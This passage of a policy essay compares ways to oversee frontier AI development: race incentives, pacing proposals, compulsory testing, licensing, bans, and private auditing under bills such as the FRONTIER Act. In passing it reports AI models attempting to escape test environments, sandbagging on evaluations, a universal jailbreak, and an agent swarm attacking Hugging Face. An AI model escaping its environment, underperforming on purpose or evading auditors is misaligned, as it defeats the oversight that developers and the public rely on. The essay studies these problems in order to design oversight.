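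*L* raises a different problem, because someone who counts human extinction as the loss of all future generations can make it so large that nearly any measure passes, however small the other numbers are. The inequality then can't help anyone choose between measures, since a light audit and a worldwide police state would both pass. Comparing them requires an estimate of the harm each could do.

The inequality also leaves out consent. It adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Two projects with identical values for every term get the same score, even if one shares its benefits with everyone at risk and the other sends them to shareholders. Hansson would regard the second as a much more serious wrong. A low score would not answer Pettit either, because his complaint about unchecked power does not depend on the size of the expected loss. Someone who accepts either view can still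 use the inequality to choose between forms of oversight, but would not exempt a developer from all scrutiny because the calculation favored it.

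## The case for public power over development, up to a ban

People who want governments to control AI development usually begin by arguing that a company that slows down to be safe may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't. They add that private auditors cannot force a company to do anything, and that a decision affecting everyone should be made by institutions in which everyone has some say. They agree much less about how much power governments need, and their proposals range from compulsory safety tests to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

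### Why slowing down alone is hard

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100 units. If both race or both slow down, they split it equally. If only one slows down, the one that races takes 80. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the market is 10% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. Each developer's expected payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

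| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A races** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Whatever B does, A gains 19 by racing, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 35 each, although each would have had 45 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else is worse off too, since the risk of catastrophe has tripled, and the table does not include their losses.

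A promise between the developers would not help much, because each would gain 19 by breaking it. A law could help if the expected penalty for racing exceeded 19. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 38. If they catch a tenth, it has to exceed 190, more than the whole market is worth. A government with weak inspectors would therefore need penalties that could ruin a company.

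The table includes only the money developers could lose. Suppose each developer would also lose a further amount *D* in a catastrophe. Racing adds ten percentage points to the risk, so a developer would slow down voluntarily if *D* were above 190. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction should set *D* far higher, so it is puzzling that people who think this still race.

One explanation is that they think a single racer creates nearly all the danger. If the risk with one racer is 28% instead of 20%, a developer that slows down while its rival races removes only two percentage points of risk, which is worth the lost business only if *D* is above 1,030. If the rival has slowed down, slowing down too is worthwhile once *D* is above 70. Between those figures, each developer will slow down if it is confident that the other will, and race otherwise. Proof of each other's conduct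 would then help more than a fine, and an auditor with no legal powers might be able to provide it. So the race argument supports public power most clearly when developers would race even if they trusted their rival to slow down.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the top American laboratories usually trail one another by a few months at most and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But at least one major rival, Google, evidently did not wait. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, after OpenAI had announced its own pause in September.

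Still, both companies did slow down without a law requiring it. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is poor evidence of how many customers a company might lose over a year, and investors were also reacting to a proposal that would restrict Anthropic's rivals. But the rise counts against the idea that restraint always hurts a company in the market. The restraint has lasted only weeks so far, and people who think safety research needs years have much more reason to doubt that companies will hold back that long on their own.

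### What the industry's own calls for pacing ask for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by AI company employees, asked the US government to prepare an international mechanism for slowing AI development, which is a weaker request than asking it to use one. Someone would still have to decide when to use the mechanism, and the companies that employ the signatories would hold most of the evidence for that decision.

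Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further in September, asking developers to slow down now. His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to get authoritarian governments to join. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

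He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He admitted that some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards until then, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

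David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the plan lacks force. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because they are backed by serious government penalties. He says that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation, but he does not accuse Amodei of insincerity.

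Karpf's criticism of the September plan is fair, but Amodei has since partly addressed it. In November he proposed principles for legislation on the pace of development, and in a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

Even excellent private auditors would not settle who should decide whether development goes ahead. Suppose an auditor with complete access correctly concluded that a training run had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of producing cures for several cancers. The decision would still depend on how much risk people should accept for how much benefit, and neither the auditor nor the company has any special right to answer that. Legislatures often answer such questions badly, but voters can replace legislators, and courts can hear complaints about the officials who carry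 out the law. This argument would hold even if the company had no competitors to race against.

### Compulsory testing and speed limits

The main proposals differ in who makes the decision, what evidence they use and how early they can intervene.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing | A government agency | Tests by its own staff or by approved private bodies | Before release, or before training and internal use in stricter versions |
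| Resident inspection | A regulator, advised by inspectors at the company | Internal records, conversations with staff and daily observation | Throughout development |
| Licensing | An agency whose permission the developer needs | The developer's own case that its plans are safe | Before development, and again before release |
| International inspectorate | Governments, through a joint body | National declarations, chip counts and site visits | Before and during large training runs |
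| Prohibition | Legislators or treaty members, in advance | Signs that somebody has crossed a fixed line | Before anyone builds the system |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a form of compulsory testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of American aircraft. Any AI model above a certain level of computing power would undergo tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorize private bodies to do so and inspect their work. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wanted to confine this power to the four areas and to protect companies from political favoritism. He also said that tougher rules might be necessary if AI systems came to resemble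 weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes, perhaps relatively soon.

The June proposal concentrated on release. A developer that failed the test could have kept the model and used it to help build the next one. The November version closes much of this gap. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block both, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). That commentary is hostile and describes the whole plan as self-serving.

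Amodei also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to work on future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it gives people time to study each model before it influences the next one.

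A rule like this limits how many generations of models can appear in a year, but not how much better each one can be. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. The rule would also do little at first if new generations already arrive more slowly than the wait allows. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, may have had this in mind when he said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The exemption for safety work could also cause trouble, because a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful.

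The commentator thezvi supports compulsory tests but doubts they would have much effect on their own. The major laboratories already test their models before release, and he expects a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the law with a risk report it didn't take seriously. A test restrains a developer only if somebody has decided in advance which results would be unacceptable and is willing to act if they occur.

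### Inspectors who stay on site

Much of what makes a model dangerous happens between tests. Governments deal with the same problem in nuclear power and banking by stationing inspectors inside the companies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear site. They live nearby and can turn up at any hour. They watch the control room, walk around the plant, and read the operator's records of faults. The commission moves them to another site after several years so that they do not become too close to the staff. They report problems to the commission, which can order the plant to shut down.

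The commission can also measure the seriousness of many faults by estimating how much each one raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million gets a green rating, while an increase of more than one in ten thousand gets a red rating and brings much heavier scrutiny. Inspectors and operators agree on this measure even when they dispute a particular estimate.

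An evaluator can count how often an AI model tries to escape its test environment, but nobody has an accepted method for turning that count into a yearly probability of disaster. A resident inspector at an AI company could therefore usefully report that staff had ignored their own safety rules, but could not say whether the rules were good enough. Shutting down an AI system is less final than shutting down a reactor. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so a copy may be running somewhere else by the time an inspector closes the data center.

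Teams of bank examiners work on site at the largest American banks for much of the year, reading loan files and internal risk reports and questioning managers. They rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. If managers do not fix a problem, regulators can fine the bank, restrict its business, remove its officers or, in the end, close it.

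Even so, Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. Karpf is right that examiners need penalties behind them, but regulators had penalties in this case and were slow to use them. An AI regulator would probably find it harder to act, because bank examiners at least have capital ratios to point to. The government can also repay depositors when a bank fails, but it could not compensate people for some of the harms they fear from superintelligence.

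### Licensing

Licensing makes a developer wait for an agency's approval, whereas compulsory testing usually lets it proceed unless the government objects. Gaps in the evidence therefore count against the developer under licensing, which is an important advantage when nobody understands the danger well. But licensing also gives officials a great deal of power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that even Amodei's milder plan includes no way to align the officials who would control it.

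A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines licensing with a ban on superintelligence. Companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the department finished its rules. That limit is a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

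A licensing agency has to know what a good application looks like. Aviation regulators can certify a wing because engineers understand how wings fail. For AI, the usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If he is right, an honest agency would have to refuse every such model, and licensing would amount to a ban. An agency under commercial and political pressure would be more likely to approve some of them on weak arguments.

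### An international inspectorate

A country's laws apply only to companies within its reach. Suppose A in the earlier table is American, B is Chinese, and an American law makes A slow down while B continues to race. The risk of catastrophe falls from 30% to 20%, but A's payoff falls from 35 to 16 and B's rises to 64. An American legislator could fairly say that the law had made the world safer but had also given the industry to China.

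OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could solve this problem. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. If the figures do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

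The IAEA cannot force a country to comply, and it has not always detected violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared sites. The agency responded with a stronger agreement, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled its inspectors and went on to test nuclear weapons.

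An AI inspectorate would also have a membership problem. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections does not require the five countries it recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to open their weapons programs to inspectors. Those two countries lead the world in AI, so an AI agency would have to begin with a kind of inspection that the nuclear system has never imposed on them.

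Plutonium is scarce, physical and hard to make, whereas AI models are easy to copy, so a national total of models would mean little. The closest AI equivalent to plutonium is the chip. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and thousands of them running together use enough electricity to be noticeable. Inspectors who counted chips could work out how large a training run a country could attempt, but they would know much less about what its researchers had learned to do with a given number of chips.

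In June, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to coordinate their rules, share chips and withhold them from adversaries. The coalition would grow and could eventually include the whole world. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that he repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but mostly ignores the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. The criticism has some force, because the most important nuclear agreements were between enemies, and a coalition that keeps chips from China gives the Chinese government little reason to welcome inspectors.

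After Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The two governments have since taken at least one small step. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. But a hotline lets each government choose what to disclose, which falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

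### Prohibition

Some people think all of these measures are too weak because each allows work on superintelligence to continue. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and public support, but it did not say who would enforce the prohibition or how to establish the consensus. Leaving these questions open helped it attract signatures from people who agree on little else, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, but a government could not enact it as written.

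Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a more detailed plan for a ban in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to declare and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to operate in a monitored facility. The most intrusive part of the plan would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, even if it is ordinary academic work. The researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

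The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and make an international ban official American policy. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress at the time. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to revive it in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

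The bill's definition of superintelligence may cause more trouble than its penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That includes AGI as most people use the term, so the bill would permanently ban something that OpenAI wants to give to everyone on Earth. A developer and a regulator could argue for years about whether a particular model already qualifies. The alternative definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that no one can safely test in full.

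Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The pause would be meant to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, neither a unilateral pause nor Amodei's extra year or two would be enough.

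Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. An agreement that verifiably included China would remove the first reason but leave the other two. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. His answer would show how much of his disagreement with supporters of a ban is about China and how much is about whether superintelligence can be safe at all.

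### Whether oversight makes the project look acceptable

Supporters of a ban also argue that oversight may help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Westover expects case-by-case approval to lead to "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Once a regulator has approved a model, legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, and customers and investors will worry less. A regulator that has approved ten models may also find it awkward to explain why it is rejecting the eleventh.

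Westover adds that approval comes too late even if it is honest. He compares relying on it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company can also do harm without deploying anything, for example if somebody steals its research methods and uses them to build a dangerous model.

This is a serious objection to any regulator that declares models safe, but it applies less to one that only reports what it finds. Inspectors could publish their test results and any broken commitments without issuing a certificate. Amodei has also argued that obeying AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which would make a certificate less valuable. Neither measure would stop a company from boasting about its inspections.

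A ban would need inspectors as well. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found. MIRI's treaty depends on keeping track of chips and checking how their owners use them. Even the Statement on Superintelligence makes lifting the ban depend on a scientific consensus, which researchers could hardly reach without good evidence about the most advanced models.

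Supporters of a ban can reply that their inspectors would have an easier job. Checking whether a training run used more than 10^24 operations is much simpler than judging whether the resulting model is safe. That advantage is real, but it may not last. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match what had required 10^25 a little over two years earlier. A fixed limit would slowly become too loose, so treaty members would have to keep lowering it. To decide how far, they would need people who could closely examine what the models still allowed can do.

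## The case for independent private auditors

Governments employ few of the people who can examine a frontier model closely. Supporters of private auditing therefore want private organizations, independent of the developers, to do most of the examining under government supervision. They usually compare this to financial auditing, in which accounting firms inspect a company's private books and give an opinion on its published accounts, while a public regulator oversees the firms.

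*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out a detailed design for AI audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Some of his 47 co-authors work at organizations that could carry them out, including METR, so the group has a stake in the idea, although many of its members are academics.

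### Why not leave auditing to the state

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that any federal AI regulator would work for the president. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. He objects for the same reason to the department in Sanders's bill, to Senator John Thune's idea of an office that could block releases, and to a Treasury plan for an industry body that reports to a Treasury official. In each case, the president could fire the person in charge and could use that power to delay a critic's model or get a friend's model approved without proper review.

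Governments may also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues think most of them struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that frontier models change faster than public bodies can adapt. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample. Gadinis mentions that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request) and published the result. Private auditors would face the same shortage of specialists, since they also compete with AI companies for researchers. Their main advantage is flexibility, because a lead auditor can hire a biosecurity group for one job and a team of hackers for the next.

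Audits can also help people who have no legal power over a developer. A hospital cannot investigate the company that built a model it wants to use, but it could read an auditor's report. Insurers have a similar problem. Suppose an insurer covers two developers and cannot tell which is careful. It expects to pay out $10 million a year for the careful one and $50 million for the careless one, so it charges each $30 million. The careful developer overpays by $20 million and would gladly buy a $1 million audit that proved it was careful. The insurer would then charge the other developer $50 million unless it too produced a good audit. Companies might therefore pay for audits without any law requiring them.

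Insurance works much less well for the worst outcomes. An insurer that pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so it has little financial reason to look for the larger danger.

Developers that would slow down only if they trusted their rivals to do the same would need stronger proof than insurers would. A rival has an obvious motive to deceive them, so an audit that relied on the rival's word for important points would not reassure them.

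### What an auditor would examine

In the design by Brundage and colleagues, the auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. The auditor also compares the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both tasks require confidential information. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior (including loss of control), theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

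Proponents of private auditing want auditors to judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has far fewer safeguards. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after an auditor tests it. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm as part of an agent that breaks a task into innocent-looking steps. Good security on the public service is of little use if a thief can copy the model from a badly protected research server.

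Auditors would therefore also inspect the company's computing hardware and its management. Records of chip use can reveal an undisclosed training run, and interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip a check the written policy requires. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new checks after a major training run or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that engineers can change in minutes. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may when a client withholds records.

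### The four assurance levels

How much anyone should rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
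| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They describe the costs as very uncertain, and for the last two dates they assume that somebody starts investing heavily soon. To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that none of its models can carry out a novel cyberattack without human help.

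At AAL-1, auditors test one system from the outside. They send requests to several versions of it, read its chain of thought and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also see a few internal documents and interview some key staff. They could conclude that they found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that this system can carry out such an attack. But even if 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence), so someone who made 1,000 attempts could expect about ten successes. More skilled testers might also have succeeded where these failed. The audit also provides hardly any evidence about the developer's other models, although the claim covers all of them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

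At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of past incidents and the developer's full safety case. They interview staff in several departments and can examine some of the model's internal workings for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They can also check that the model on sale is the one they tested. For the cyberattack claim, they could repeat the developer's tests and confirm that the developer followed its release rules. METR's new position inside Anthropic seems closest to this level.

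An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but it depends on sampling. If a developer runs 20 models and two of them can carry out attacks, auditors who examine five at random will miss both 55% of the time. A dishonest developer could make a miss more likely by steering auditors away from the dangerous models.

At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system, read internal messages about safety and interview anyone relevant. They stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also try to account for all the computing power the company uses, which lets them check for hidden training runs. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in three months, and documented projects and idle time explain 97. The auditors would then ask whether the three unexplained units were enough to train a dangerous model. If not, they could conclude that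 the company had not hidden a training run of that size. They could still be wrong if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or several people had colluded. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very skeptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were extremely high.

AAL-4 assumes that the developer is trying to cheat. Chips would produce records of their work that nobody could secretly alter, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would make surprise visits, and employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. The auditors could then detect even fairly small secret training runs, unless the developer had found a completely new way to evade them. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might eventually need audits this strict to check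 each other's compliance with an agreement.

The higher levels do much more to prevent deception than to reduce scientific uncertainty. An AAL-4 audit could show that the developer had disclosed every model and tested each one honestly, but it could not prove that the tests would reveal every dangerous ability. The developer's own scientists may not know whether they would.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The fee would not be much of an obstacle. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball estimates that the average financial audit costs less than 0.10% of revenue, a rough figure he obtained with the help of an OpenAI model. Neither number includes staff time or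 the cost of any delay.

### How a licensed verifier would work

Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made an early proposal for this kind of system, which they called "regulatory markets," in 2019 and returned to it in a 2023 paper. Clark was at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, a government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government could revoke the license of any that missed its targets.

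Several American bills use a milder form of this idea, in which a government licenses or recognizes private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check developers' safety work. The most ambitious bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with four colleagues in July.

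Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would get developers to correct problems. Any developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the previous three years would have to retain a licensed IVO. The developer would choose its own IVO, which creates an obvious risk of bias, and the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest. The revenue threshold would exempt Safe Superintelligence. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheap to build.

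The IVO would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and its work would include models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, it would report its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer could not withhold them. It would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

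If the IVO found a problem, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it had responded or planned to respond. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the report. Penalties of up to $1 million a day would apply to a developer that failed to retain an IVO, give it access or file the required documents. They would not clearly apply to one that filed everything on time but rejected the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary could write rules making some corrections compulsory.

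The bill is much tougher in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. Developers could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, which offers some protection against the political misuse that Gadinis fears.

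A developer that passed an IVO's assessment could still be sued, but the IVO would be almost completely immune. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all. Without some protection, few organizations would take a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but this much protection would remove most of the pressure that lawsuits put on careless auditors in other industries.

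The bill relies on licensing instead. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says it wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, though the IVO could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer ignored. Revoking licenses would work well if accidents were frequent, because they would quickly reveal which IVOs were doing a bad job, but catastrophes are expected to be rare. An IVO whose poor methods allowed a 1% yearly chance of disaster would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge an IVO's methods as well as its results, which requires much of the expertise that governments supposedly lack.

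Licensing also reduces the speed advantage. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have a year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one that could take a client. Even if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary issued the first license on the same day as the rules, no developer would have to retain an IVO until the middle of 2028.

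The bill is unlikely to become law that soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What California and Illinois have done

California already has an IVO law, but a much weaker one. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which lets developers choose whether to use an IVO (the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. Developers can pay IVOs at market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

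According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early, stronger version of the bill would have protected developers in court if a certified model hurt somebody. The court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. That seems a better rule, since a favorable audit from 2028 may be a poor guide to how carefully the developer behaved in 2029. The legislature also dropped a state commission that, according to a California State Assembly analysis, would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The final law provides a way to identify qualified auditors, but it does not specify how safe a developer has to be.

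| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Pending in a House committee in September 2026 | The largest developers must retain a licensed IVO |
| SB 813 (California) | Signed September 9, 2026; in effect from January 1, 2027 | The state will recognize IVOs, but developers need not use them |
| AB 1405 (California) | Signed September 9, 2026 | The state will keep a register of AI auditors |
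| SB 315 (Illinois) | A state statute, according to Trahan's office | Annual audits from 2028 |

AB 1405 covers AI auditors generally, while SB 813 covers those who want recognition as IVOs. AB 1405's register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version of the bill would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct, and the state expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

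Illinois' annual audits might never start. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to displace Illinois' SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States could no longer impose their own duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers. If the bill passed, a federal audit would replace Illinois' scheduled one and might begin at about the same time. Even while Congress is only discussing it, state legislators might hesitate to write rules that could soon be void.

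### Standards without an agency

A week after California passed its two laws, Gadinis asked what the newly registered inspectors would be "inspecting against". He wants an independent board to write standards for frontier developers, and auditors to check that developers meet them. His model is the International Accounting Standards Committee, which professional accounting bodies set up in 1973. It remained a kind of club until the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's full-time members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto board appointments but has had no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

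The history supports Gadinis's claim that private experts can write rules that governments trust. But the accountants needed 28 years to make their board independent, and they did so under pressure from a government agency that he says now answers to the White House. An AI standards board would have the same problem. If a law made its standards binding, a president could pressure the officials who enforce them, and if no law did, a developer could ignore them. Gadinis's design would keep the president from rewriting the standards directly, which would make political interference harder but not impossible.

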